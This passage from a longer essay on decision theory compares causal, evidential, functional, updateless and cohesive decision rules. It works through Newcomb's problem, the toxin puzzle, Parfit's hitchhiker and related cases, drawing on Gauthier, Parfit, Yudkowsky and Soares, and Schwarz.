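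A causal decision theorist can compare late binding to a vaccination after infection, since it isn't odd for an injection to be valuable one day and useless the next. The comparison works for a predictor who has only recorded a fixed trait. It works less well for the researcher, who uses the old code to forecast whether the system will rewrite itself and would have spared a system that was going to do so. CDT gives no weight to this connection because the rewriting doesn't cause the forecast.

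Yudkowsky and Soares consider CDT defective because an agent who follows it should stop using it for future dilemmas but keep using it for those already under way. They report that Burgess and the philosopher James Joyce accept this inconsistency over time as rational. The causal theorist's position is at least coherent, since she evaluates a change of rule by its effects, as she does everything else, and those effects depend on when she makes the change. It is a further question whether the value of binding yourself implies that you should act the same way when you are not bound.

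### The two-bindings test

If CDT agents want to bind themselves in Newcomb's problem, would they also want to in the smoking lesion? The two problems look alike because in each, something the agent cannot now affect settles whether she gets the equivalent of $1,000,000, and she chooses whether to take a further $1,000. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent cannot consistently take one box and also smoke.

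Yudkowsky tests the likeness between Newcomb's problem and the lesion case with a version in which a gene inclines people to chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses. An agent would have reason to resolve irrevocably to take one box, but not to resolve irrevocably against chewing gum. Yudkowsky and Soares restate the test with smoking. They offer a CDT agent one binding to take a single box, which takes effect before the prediction, and another not to smoke, which takes effect before her cancer spreads. She accepts the first, which is worth $979,000 to her. She refuses the second because it would cost her the $1,000 pleasure of smoking without changing her chance of cancer.

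It does not matter that the lesion is already there when she receives the second offer. Even if she could bind herself before it formed, not smoking would do nothing to prevent it. In Newcomb's problem, her disposition to take one box influences the prediction, whereas in the smoking lesion, the lesion influences her disposition to smoke.

The test therefore shows that the two cases differ even by CDT's standards. It also shows that one agent can take one box and smoke without changing her theory, if she can bind herself in time. It does not show that an unbound agent should take one box. If we offer the first binding after the prediction, she refuses both and again treats the two cases alike. Yudkowsky and Soares think the difference should still matter at that point, because the predictor modelled her reasoning and the lesion did not. A two-boxer can accept this description of the predictor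 but deny that it gives her any reason to leave $1,000 behind.

### Paying not to know

An EDT agent who cannot bind herself sometimes has another way to control her later choice. Isaacs and Levinstein describe Optional Newcomb, in which the predictor has already filled box B or left it empty. The experimenters will tell you what is in the box before you choose, unless you pay them $1. The predictor is highly reliable at predicting both whether you will pay and how many boxes you will take.

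An agent following EDT works backwards from the later choice. If she declines to pay, she will learn what is in box B and, as with the see-through boxes, take both boxes. With a 99% accurate predictor, she then expects $11,000. If she pays, she will not know what is in box B when she chooses, so she will take only that box and expects $990,000 − $1 = $989,999. She therefore pays the dollar, and would pay up to $979,000.

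She would do slightly better by keeping her dollar and committing her later self to one box. Isaacs and Levinstein stipulate that she can't, so ignorance is her second-best option. It is of no use to a CDT agent, who takes both boxes whether or not she knows what is inside, and who therefore won't pay even a cent. (CDT agents have their own cases of paying to avoid a choice, when they foresee that they would accept a bad offer.)

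Yudkowsky and Soares call it a commonplace of economic theory that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make her worse off. The usual argument that avoiding free and accurate information is irrational is that she can always ignore what she learns and choose as she would have without it. This assumes that looking doesn't change the probabilities of what she will find, and that she will be able to ignore it. The EDT agent accepts neither assumption. She thinks box B is 99% likely to be full if she pays to stay ignorant and 1% likely if she looks, and she knows that she won't be able to ignore what she sees.

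Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, makes a more general objection to EDT, arguing that it violates a principle called Desire Reflection and that CDT does not. The principle is his way of making precise the thought that someone who chooses rationally can't predict her own later regret. In Schwarz's informal version, if something is desirable given every answer to some question, then it is desirable without an answer. An EDT agent prefers to take both boxes given that box B is full, and also given that it is empty, but she prefers to take only one when she doesn't know whether it is full.

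Defenders of EDT have to say what is wrong with Desire Reflection. The obvious objection is that it compares the two choices separately under each answer, but her choice is evidence about which answer is true, so the weight given to each answer should depend on the choice. This is also the reason for taking one box in Newcomb's problem under EDT. Anyone who rejected it there will reject it here, so Desire Reflection is unlikely to move many people who have already made up their minds about that problem.

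Whatever we think of the principle, the EDT agent's dollar buys a different choice of boxes, which is worth something by her own standards. She is like Ulysses' sailors, who blocked their ears so that they would not steer towards the Sirens. The comparison is awkward because the Sirens' song overpowers people's judgement, whereas the EDT agent expects to reason perfectly well after looking into the box and merely disagrees now with the conclusion she would reach.

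Isaacs and Levinstein think EDT fares worse in a case where no later choice is at stake. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, they show him a light that is red with probability 90% after tails and 10% after heads, and green otherwise. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. After each round, they erase his memory of it. John sees red, and he is certain that he makes the same decision every time he sees red.

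If he doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 0.9. If he pays, the red light in front of him may be one he rigged in the first round after a red light, an honest first-round light, or an honest second-round light that followed a green one.

In the last of these cases, the red and green lights cancel out and his probability of torture is 0.5. In the others it is 0.9. Since he can't tell which case he is in, his overall probability is between the two. EDT therefore tells him to pay, although the dollar affects only the lights, not the coin or anything he will later do about it. The calculation relies on a disputed view of how someone should update when he may have lost his memory, and Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that a rival view, the Relevance Limiting Thesis, would undo it.

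## Keeping a plan without being bound

A traveller stranded in a desert probably can't sign a binding contract or place an irrevocable bank order. She could still plan to pay the driver and then, with nothing external forcing her, pay him in town simply because she had planned to. This is called resolve. One obstacle is that she may be unable to form the plan sincerely if she can foresee that she will abandon it. Another is that even if she does form it, abandoning it may be the only rational choice once she is safe.

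### Intending to drink the toxin

The toxin puzzle isolates the difficulty of forming the plan, because a billionaire pays you for intending to drink a toxin, whether or not you drink it. In the original version, from Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a brain scanner checks at midnight whether you intend to drink the toxin the next afternoon. If you intend to, a million dollars is in your account by ten in the morning.

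You would gladly accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking won't change that. If you plan to change your mind after midnight, you don't intend to drink. Your son suggests hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, but your daughter, a lawyer, finds that the contract forbids outside incentives, hypnosis and deliberate forgetting.

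Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act based on reasons for the act, so you can't form one at will. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. You therefore can't form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. Our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe. Parfit's hitchhiker has the same problem, since he can't decide to pay if he knows he won't.

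The hitchhiker's case differs from the toxin puzzle in what earns the reward. Someone who sincerely intends to drink the toxin but changes his mind the next morning still gets the million and stays well. If the hitchhiker's driver forecasts payment, he is trying to foresee just such a change of mind, and a traveller who would change his mind in town gets the ride only one time in a hundred. Kavka also removes any evidence that people who drink are more likely to win. In his story, your nephew, a private investigator, finds that nobody has received the offer before, or that past winners drank less often than past losers. The toxin puzzle therefore resembles the version of the hitchhiker's case in which the driver detects only sincerity.

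In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) builds a mathematical model to find the best course of action. The model's solution is an irrational act, so he considers the model useless to a rational player, though he thinks we can learn something about intention from its failure.

### Sophisticated and resolute choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes problems in which a series of choices serves someone badly even though each choice seems to suit her concerns. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen credits Strotz with distinguishing myopic from sophisticated approaches to such problems. A myopic chooser adopts whatever plan looks best now, without asking whether she will keep to it. In the desert she plans to pay, but the driver foresees that she would refuse once in town, even if she doesn't foresee it herself.

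A sophisticated chooser plans by predicting her own later choices. She predicts that in town she will refuse to pay unless something binds her, so she rules out every plan that relies on her paying voluntarily. If a lawyer offers to hold a deposit for a $500 fee, she accepts. Her expected result is −$11,490, which is $500 worse than the −$10,990 of someone who would pay anyway, but far better than the −$990,000 she would expect without the deposit. If there is no lawyer, she is rescued only when the driver wrongly predicts that she will pay.

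McClennen defends a third approach, resolute choice. A resolute traveller adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and fits her later choices to it. She pays in town because she planned to, and her expected result is −$10,990 without any lawyer. McClennen thinks standard expected utility theory leaves out rational people's ability to coordinate with their future selves through plans they have deliberately adopted. A resolute chooser relies on her later self to cooperate instead of planning around what that self will do, as a sophisticated chooser would.

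Resolve is easily mistaken for a preference for keeping plans. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* contrasts two explanations of why a rescued traveller pays. Either she values the rescuer's gain as well as her own, or she cares only about herself but follows a decision rule that gets people rescued. Both fit her behaviour, but the post favours the second because it assumes less about her values. A commenter replies that an ordinary dislike of breaking promises would explain the payment without a new theory of choice. If resolute people just dislike abandoning plans, they are following CDT with unusual preferences. Resolute choice is a rival to CDT only if it includes the claim that a plan can give a selfish traveller sufficient reason to pay even though she would be $1,000 better off refusing. People's ability to stick to plans doesn't establish this claim, because they can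 also stick to terrible plans out of stubbornness.

### The best course one can sincerely adopt

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to supply the missing argument by defending constrained maximisation. A straightforward maximiser always takes the act with the best expected result for herself. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people she expects to keep them too, even when she could gain by cheating. According to Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Gauthier held that a disposition is rational if having it is likely to be best for you, and that an act is rational if it results from such a disposition. Gauthier thought that people are too "translucent" to hide their intentions reliably, so a straightforward maximiser misses out on agreements that a constrained one can join.

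In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) restates the view in terms of assurances, using a story adapted from Hume. Your crops will be ready next week, and your neighbour's the week after. You would both do better by harvesting together. But once your own crops are in, helping him would only be a burden, since you are about to sell the farm and retire to Florida. He can tell whether you are sincere, and he will help only if he expects your help in return. Like the traveller, you receive the benefit before you have to do your part.

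You would do best if you sincerely assured your neighbour that you would return his help, received it and then didn't return it. Gauthier accepts that this could happen but denies that you could choose it as a single course, because giving a sincere assurance involves intending to honour it. The best course you can choose as a whole is to give the assurance and honour it. Gauthier concludes that helping your neighbour is rational because it belongs to that course.

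An objector might say that the plan gives you a reason to help, but that by then you will have a better reason not to. Gauthier replies that if you know this now, and know that you act on your best reasons, you can't give the assurance. This is so even if the plan is the weightier reason today, because you can foresee the change. You must still regard the plan as the better reason when you have to help.

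Gauthier thinks you may break an assurance if honouring it would leave you worse off than if you had never given it. He calls such an assurance foolish. If you promise to meet someone tomorrow, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for an important interview, you may break the promise. But if you offer $100 for something worth that much to you, and then realize that the owner would have taken $50, you should still pay the $100. The traveller's assurance is clearly not foolish, since without it she would very probably be dead. If she learns in town, however, that a helicopter was already on its way to collect her for free, then her assurance was foolish after all and she may keep her money.

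This test can make a rational agent miss out on a good deal, as Gauthier shows by adding chance to the harvest. Suppose that exchanging help will be worth 8 to you with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, while working alone is worth 5. The expected value of exchanging help is 6.4, so giving an assurance looks worthwhile. But if you are unlucky, honouring it would leave you with 0 instead of 5, so you wouldn't honour it. Your neighbour knows this, and he gets 10 if you return his help and 0 if you don't, so he expects 8 from helping you. He would get 9 from working alone, so he declines.

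Gauthier earlier held that you should follow whatever plan it was rational to adopt. That would preserve the deal, but it would also require people to carry out ruinous threats that had failed to deter anyone. He came to think this requirement was wrong and withdrew part of his defence of deterrence. On his revised view, you may honour a losing assurance, or carry out a failed threat, if doing so belongs to a general policy that still leaves you better off than having no such policy.

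### The argument from precommitment

Gauthier also argues from the case where you can bind yourself to drink. If the billionaire would accept a binding as evidence of your intention, you could let someone strap you to a couch overnight, with a tube in your mouth and a timed lock that releases the toxin at eight in the morning. You would have a miserable night as well as a day's illness, but the million dollars would surely be worth it. Gauthier, who thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin," says that in that case it must be rational simply to make up your mind to drink, since that gets you the million without the miserable night.

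Applied to the traveller, the argument runs as follows:

1. It is rational for her to bind herself, in the desert, to pay.
2. If it is rational to bind yourself to do something, it is rational to do it unbound.
3. So it is rational for her to pay unbound.

CDT and EDT both support the first premise, because being bound greatly improves her chance of rescue. The dispute is about the second premise, which we can call the transfer premise.

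A causal theorist will point out that the traveller has reason to bind herself because doing so helps to cause her rescue, and that this reason doesn't apply to paying once she is in town. A deposit would give her a separate reason to pay, and a bank order would leave her nothing to decide.

The couch example doesn't answer this, because it shows only that deciding to drink, if you could manage it, would be at least as valuable as binding yourself. Gauthier's imagined objector grants that but says drinking would still be irrational. Gauthier's conclusion requires that if a decision is rational, acting on it later is rational too.

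### The armed robber

Parfit describes a case in which it is rational to make yourself act irrationally. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to start shooting the man's children unless he opens the safe within five minutes. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over his gold, the robber may kill the whole family so that nobody can identify his car. If the man refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious.

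The man drinks a drug that makes him extremely irrational for a short time. He then says that he loves his children and therefore asks the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says it is agony and asks him to continue. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to flee. The robber also has less reason to kill a man who is too irrational to write down his number plate.

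Taking the drug was rational, and it would be irrational for the man to cure himself before the robber leaves, but Parfit says the man's actions under the drug are still very irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality" and uses it to reject the principle that acting on a motive can't be irrational if the motive was rational to acquire and would be irrational to lose.

In reply, Gauthier claimed that the man's crazy behaviour is rational on any view, because it persuades the robber that threats won't work. Parfit therefore changes the case so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man still beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, but these acts no longer persuade anyone of anything. On Gauthier's view they would still be rational, since they result from the best disposition for him to have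 during those minutes. Parfit finds this very hard to believe, and it is hard to disagree.

The revised case refutes the transfer premise as it stands. It was rational for the man to put himself in a state in which he would burn his manuscripts, but it would not be rational to burn them while sober. A defender can still narrow the premise to acts that are the purpose of a binding, and perhaps that version holds. Paying is the purpose of the traveller's binding, whereas the man took the drug to become immune to threats, and burning his manuscripts is a side effect.

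### A threat over a coconut

Parfit has another case that tests the narrower premise. Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb and has made himself someone who always carries out his threats, which lets him enslave the other. The slave then makes himself someone who always ignores threats. This is rational, because the bomber can see the change and should stop threatening him. But the bomber has a lapse of memory and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If the slave ignores the threat, both will die. Parfit thinks it would plainly be irrational to ignore this threat, even though the slave changed himself in order to ignore threats.

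Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring the threat was rational. He later held that you should act on a disposition only if you still have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better. This gives defenders of paying the distinction they need between the traveller and the slave. The traveller still has that reason, because her disposition got her out of the desert, but the slave doesn't, because his is about to kill him.

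Parfit then supposes that the slave's disposition to ignore threats once saved his life, by stopping him from obeying an order that would have killed him. He also supposes that a rescue party has just landed, so the slave will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. Acquiring the disposition did make the slave's life go better, so under the revised rule he should keep the coconut and die. Gauthier could revise the rule again, so that you should act on a disposition only while having it still benefits you. The slave should then hand over the coconut. But the traveller's disposition to pay stopped benefiting her when she reached town, so under this rule she should keep her $1,000.

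The test for a single assurance in *Assure and Threaten*, which Parfit's paper doesn't discuss, may avoid the problem. It compares honouring the assurance with never having given it, so the traveller counts the ride she got in exchange for her promise, but the slave can't count an old escape unrelated to the coconut. However, Gauthier needs general policies to justify keeping risky agreements that turn out badly, and a policy is judged by all its benefits, including past ones. If the slave's disposition counts as a policy, the problem returns. The argument for paying is strongest when limited to particular exchanges in which the agent has already received what she bargained for.

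### Good dispositions and irrational acts

A causal theorist can say that it is good to be disposed to pay but irrational to pay. Parfit takes this view of the self-interest theory. It has the odd consequence that a traveller who can change her disposition in the desert can't avoid acting irrationally. She acts irrationally in the desert if she doesn't change it, and will act irrationally in town, by paying, if she does. One might object that no theory can require the impossible. Parfit replies that any plausible theory has the same consequence for the man facing the robber, who acts irrationally if he doesn't take the drug and will act irrationally if he does.

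Gauthier objects that this position makes a rational agent work around her own rationality to get what she wants, though he doesn't claim that it is inconsistent. He would call a way of deliberating rational if using it best serves the agent's aim, counting both the results of the acts it selects and the benefits of the assurances it lets her give. A traveller who deliberates this way can make a sincere promise, so she gets the ride.

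Parfit objects that a useful belief about rationality may still be false. He imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless they are called Bertie and are wearing a pink bow tie. Holding this belief would pay, but it wouldn't make the belief true. Similarly, the traveller would benefit from believing that it is rational to pay, but this doesn't show that it is. (Whether higher payoffs can support a decision theory in some other way is a separate question.)

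The two sides also disagree about whether accepting a policy means accepting the acts that go with it. Lewis held that it could be rational to intend to retaliate against a nuclear attack but irrational to retaliate. Gauthier replied that if you accept a policy, you can't consistently reject the actions it requires. Parfit answered that the policy doesn't require them, because only the intention is needed to deter an enemy. He saw the acts as unwelcome side effects of the intention.

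This answer fits the toxin puzzle, since the billionaire pays for the intention alone. It is less convincing in Parfit's hitchhiker, where the driver predicts whether the traveller will pay, because someone who would form the intention and then drop it rarely gets the ride. Causal theorists reply that the driver can respond only to what the traveller is like in the desert, and that paying later does not cause the rescue. Other theorists deny that only causation matters, and build the plan into the decision rule.

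### Rational choices that conflict over time

Burgess advises committing early to taking one box but taking both when the time comes, and so in effect denies the transfer premise. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, he and Joyce accept that rational choices can conflict over time in this way.

The toxin puzzle raises a problem for the advice to commit. If committing means making up your mind, an agent who knows that she will rationally take both boxes later can't commit to taking only one. She needs a binding device or some way to stop being rational. A traveller with neither will probably die in the desert without having made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Joyce thinks the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Joyce could say the same of the driver, which would explain why the traveller dies but wouldn't give the traveller a way to survive.

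Hoefer, Viger and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, reject the assumption that a decision is over before the act begins. They compare deciding to a golf swing, which is effective only if it includes a follow-through after the ball has left the club. They argue that a rational person's intentions are psychologically coherent over time. This links her choice to the prediction through a common cause, and they conclude that she should take one box. If they are right, planning to pay and paying could be parts of one decision, and the argument would not need to infer that paying is rational from the rationality of planning to pay.

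The golf comparison supports less than this. A golfer who plans to stop the club at the moment of impact will probably hit the ball badly, but if someone grabs the club just after a good shot, the ball goes just as far. Similarly, a traveller who plans to refuse to pay will probably not get her ride, but she loses nothing by refusing once she is in town. Coherence over time doesn't require her to pay either. It rules out planning to pay and then refusing for no new reason, but a sophisticated chooser who expected all along to refuse is coherent.

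## Choosing as though one had been bound: functional, updateless and cohesive decision theory

A traveller with no lawyer or bank order to bind her could still survive the desert if she followed a different decision rule, under which she pays in town because she would have bound herself to pay if she could. Meacham explains why willpower alone can't replace such a rule. An agent who can bind herself could be someone with extra options, or someone who always carries out her plans. Binding in the second sense doesn't help an agent who follows CDT or EDT, because either her plan agrees with the theory and she would have done the same thing anyway, or it conflicts with the theory and she stops following the theory when she carries it out.

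### Choosing a plan from the start

In Meacham's cohesive decision theory, a decision problem consists of the agent's current degrees of belief, her utilities and the acts open to her. A comprehensive strategy assigns one available act to every decision problem she could face. The agent should follow the strategy that looks best by her initial degrees of belief, doing whatever it prescribes for the problem she now faces. Isaacs and Levinstein summarize this roughly as doing whatever you would have wanted to bind yourself to at the beginning of your life, before anyone made any predictions. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box because doing so fits this hypothetical plan, not because it is good news.

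The rule's "looks best" can still be read causally or evidentially. On the causal reading, the agent counts only what binding herself at the start would have caused. On the evidential reading, she also counts what it would have been evidence for.

Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory (UDT) in a 2009 blog post, "Towards a New Decision Theory". An agent who follows UDT picks the policy that looks best from her prior, the probabilities she had before observing anything. Her later observations determine which part of the policy she carries out, but they don't change the probabilities she uses to judge it. UDT differs from the cohesive rule mainly in what the agent takes herself to be. A cohesive agent is a person whose life began at a certain time, whereas Dai's agent is a computation, so her policy settles what every copy of that computation does, including any copy inside a predictor's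 model of her.

An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) chooses whichever output of its decision procedure would have the best results, given that accurate predictions of the procedure would vary with that output. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that such agents need neither ratification nor precommitment, because they can "adopt the optimal predisposition on the fly".

| Rule | What the agent chooses | Probabilities she uses | What varies with the choice |
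|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesive | A strategy for every decision problem | Those she started with | What binding herself at the start would have caused (or, in the evidential version, indicated) |
| UDT | A policy | Her prior | Whatever depends on her computation, including its copies |
| FDT | The output of her procedure for the present observation | Those not conditioned on the observation | Whatever subjunctively depends on that output |

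### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the last entry in the table with two calculators, on opposite sides of the globe, that both compute 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too. Neither affects the other, and they may differ in design, but both displays depend on the same sum. Events are subjunctively dependent when they depend in this way on the output of the same procedure, whether or not one causes the other. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) say that the agent treats several implementations of one mathematical function as having identical results for logical reasons.

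Common causes don't fully explain the calculators' agreement. Two calculators on Earth share much of their history, but a calculator built by humans would also agree with one built by aliens who had discovered arithmetic independently. Not every correlation is subjunctive dependence, either. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would have left the Tokyo one pink. Ordinary causation is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe who copies the Paris calculator's display would have written something else if it had shown something else.

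In Newcomb's problem, the agent is like one calculator and the predictor's model of her is like the other. The model may be a simulation, a set of notes or a picture in the predictor's mind. An imperfect model weakens the dependence but doesn't remove it, just as a calculator occasionally disrupted by cosmic rays is still a good guide to the sum.

### The formula

CDT and FDT can be written in the same notation. P stands for the agent's probabilities, x for what she has observed and V for how much she values the result. G is a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. The operator *do* sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it and leaves the rest unchanged.

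```
CDT: choose the act a that maximizes  E[ V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x ]

FDT: choose the act a that maximizes  E[ V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a) ]
```

Under CDT, the agent varies her physical act, whereas under FDT she varies the output of her decision procedure for the inputs P, G and x, and the graph includes arrows for logical dependence as well as for causation. A CDT agent conditions on the observation x, discarding every possibility in which she would have observed something else, while an FDT agent uses x only to identify the output that she varies.

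Isaacs and Levinstein describe FDT as CDT's formula with a different line between the facts K, which the agent holds fixed, and the facts C, which she doesn't. In CDT, C contains what is downstream of her act, and in FDT it contains what is downstream of her decision procedure. When box B is opaque, this change moves the prediction from K to C, and she takes one box for the same expected $990,000 as under EDT. When the boxes are see-through, the change alone doesn't make her take one box. If she updated on seeing the million, box B would be full with probability 1 whatever she supposed about her procedure, and she would take both. FDT therefore departs from CDT in two ways, by counting logical dependence and by not updating.

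She also smokes in the smoking lesion problem, by the same formula. Yudkowsky and Soares model the lesion as giving the agent a liking for smoking that she can't detect, so she doesn't know whether she is running the procedure for people who like smoking or the one for people who don't. If p is her probability of having the lesion, then supposing that the smoker's procedure outputs "smoke" adds p × $1,000 to her expected result. It doesn't change her chance of cancer, because no arrow runs from the procedure to the disease. She refuses to pay in XOR blackmail for a similar reason. She thus takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion, whereas a CDT agent does both only if someone offers her a way to bind herself before the prediction.

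### One box in full view

Suppose the agent sees a full box B and the predictor is 99% accurate. Let q be her probability that she would take both boxes if she saw that box B was empty.

If her procedure outputs "one box" for a full box, box B is full 99% of the time, and she then gets $1,000,000. If it outputs "both boxes" for a full box, box B is full 1% of the time, and she then gets $1,001,000. In either case, when box B is empty, she gets $1,000 with probability q.

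```
One box on full:     0.99 · $1,000,000 + 0.01 · q · $1,000  =  $990,000 + $10q

Both boxes on full:  0.01 · $1,001,000 + 0.99 · q · $1,000  =  $10,010 + $990q
```

One-boxing is better by $979,990 − $980q, which is at least $979,010 whatever q is. (Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the $10,010 as "$110,00".) She should set q to 1, because the forecast ignores what she would do on seeing an empty box, so leaving the $1,000 behind in that case gains her nothing.

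The notation in this part of their paper is misleading. Yudkowsky and Soares write the quantity to be maximized as an expectation conditional on seeing a full box, but then count the cases in which the box is empty. Taken literally, the condition would give those cases no weight. One-boxing would then be worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, so FDT would agree with CDT. Their general formula contains no such condition, and their result holds only without it. "Full" must be there only to show which output the agent varies.

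In this calculation, the agent evaluates taking both boxes from a full pair by looking mostly at cases in which she never sees a full pair, and so never takes both boxes from one. If the predictor were perfect, she would look only at such cases. Schwarz uses this to show that FDT can't be a version of CDT with unusual views about what would happen if she acted differently, since "if she did A, she would do A" is trivially true in ordinary English. He suggests that FDT's defenders stop talking about what would happen if the agent performed the act and talk only about what would happen if FDT had that output, which is how the formula already reads.

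But why should she give any weight to an empty box when she is looking at a full one? A comment quoted under Schwarz's post answers, for the parallel case of blackmail, that the story leaves open whether the person being blackmailed is real or only hypothetical, part of the blackmailer's reasoning, and that the decision to pay or refuse settles which. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. That seems right unless the predictor's model is itself conscious, and the story doesn't require that it be. A defender of FDT does better to admit that the agent knows the box is full but deny that this knowledge should affect how she evaluates her options.

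### Paying in town

The same reasoning applies to the traveller's choice at the cash machine. She knows that the driver has rescued her, but she doesn't condition on it. Instead, she compares the possible outputs of her decision procedure for the observation "safe in town". Her expected result is −$10,990 if the output is "pay" and −$990,000 if it is "refuse".

She assigned these values to the two policies in the desert, and under FDT she still chooses by them in town, so refusing never starts to look better. The unknown q does not affect her choice, because a traveller whom the driver abandons has nothing to decide. She also pays under UDT and the cohesive rule, since "pay if I reach town" is the best policy by her prior and the one she would have wanted to bind herself to.

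An FDT agent in Parfit's hitchhiker pays only if the driver's judgement depends on how she decides. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a predictor who looks only at eye colour and knows that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this also takes both, since no output of her decision procedure would have changed her eye colour. Likewise, if the driver picks up people with honest-looking faces, and the traveller's face has nothing to do with her reasoning, she keeps her $1,000. A driver who detects only sincerity is an intermediate case. If the traveller knows herself well, her sincerity depends on what she would do in town, and she pays. If she could have been sincere but wrong about what she would do, her sincerity depends on it less, or perhaps not at all.

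### Where the rules come apart

The three rules agree about the hitchhiker and the see-through boxes. They disagree when something the agent could never have influenced depends on her decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, who reason alike but choose in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other does. Suppose the twins have also lived apart since birth.

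Under FDT the agent cooperates, because her twin's procedure will give the same output as hers. She also cooperates under UDT, because her policy covers both of them. Under the causal version of the cohesive rule, she considers what binding herself at the start of her life would have caused. It would not have affected her twin's choice, so she defects, and both end up with $1,000. Under the evidential version she cooperates, because adopting the strategy of cooperating is evidence that her twin has adopted it too.

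Newcomb's problem divides the rules in the same way if the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born. *Cheating Death in Damascus* allows for this, since subjunctive dependence can hold whatever the order of events. The causal cohesive agent, however, could never have affected the forecast by binding herself. "At the beginning of your life" and "before anyone made any predictions" then refer to different times, and taking one box is the better plan only when judged from the second.

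FDT as the formula defines it can also differ from UDT, because the formula varies one output at a time. For example, a stricter predictor might fill box B only if she forecasts that the agent would take one box both on seeing it full and on seeing it empty. She is right 99% of the time about whether the agent meets this condition.

| On seeing box B full | On seeing box B empty | Expected result |
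|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $990,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | $10,990 |
| Both boxes | One box | $10,010 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $11,000 |

Under both UDT and the cohesive rule, the agent takes the first policy. Under the FDT formula, her choice depends on what she expects of herself. Suppose she is sure that she would take both boxes on seeing box B empty. On seeing it full, she compares an expected $10,990 for taking only box B with $11,000 for taking both, and takes both. The same reasoning about the empty box confirms her expectation, so she ends up with the last policy, for a gain of only $10. If she had started out sure that she would leave the $1,000 on seeing box B empty, she would have expected $990,000.

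Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy, and that as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in dilemmas with several agents. The case of the stricter predictor is such a dilemma only if we count her as an agent. FDT avoids the trap and agrees with UDT if the agent chooses a policy instead of a single output.

### Supposing that a function has another output

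A decision function that outputs "one box" for a given input does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. To evaluate taking both boxes, an FDT agent has to suppose that the function outputs "both boxes", which is mathematically impossible. Schwarz objects that there are no good models for supposing mathematical impossibilities.

When mathematicians argue by contradiction, they suppose something impossible, such as that there is a largest prime, and derive an absurdity. But anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if the agent reasoned in this way, she could conclude that if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would both be empty and hold a million.

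Her probabilities also seem incoherent. While she supposes that the function has the wrong output, she presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, some of which entails that the supposition is false. Her probabilities then break the rule that whatever follows from a certainty is certain. Yudkowsky and Soares claim support from a theorem of James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximization from more basic constraints on preference and belief. Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities, so it doesn't automatically apply here.

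Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent needs to do much less than this. It only has to answer questions such as how a particular predictor's forecast would differ if the agent chose differently. People seem to handle those questions well enough when they notice that someone is predicting them.

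The comparison with the twin prime conjecture helps only while the answer is unknown. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that an FDT agent who understands Newcomb's problem is almost certain that she will take one box. She is asking what would be true if her function had an output that she knows it lacks, rather than wondering which output it has. This is more like asking what would be true if 6288 + 1048 were 3159.

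Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that causal theorists cannot fairly object, because a CDT agent who imagines taking one box while the prediction stays the same is imagining that her body does one thing while her decision function outputs another. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 when the sum is still 7336. Schwarz replies that causal theorists need not imagine this, since the agent can suppose that she takes one box, that her function outputs "one box", and that the fallible predictor has made a mistake.

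A related reply appeals to determinism. In a deterministic world only one act is possible, yet CDT has the agent imagine the others. Yudkowsky and Soares ask why imagining other outputs should be any worse. The two cases are not quite alike. For the agent to have acted differently, the past or the laws of nature would have had to be different, which can be described without contradiction, but it is contradictory to suppose a different answer to the same sum.

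Schwarz suggests that the agent could avoid the problem by supposing that she is the kind of person who takes one box in this situation, which may be false but is not impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which she imagines using a different decision function. They reject it because the predictor forecasts the output of her actual function. She would have to imagine every such predictor forecasting as though her actual function behaved like the other one, which would reintroduce the impossible supposition.

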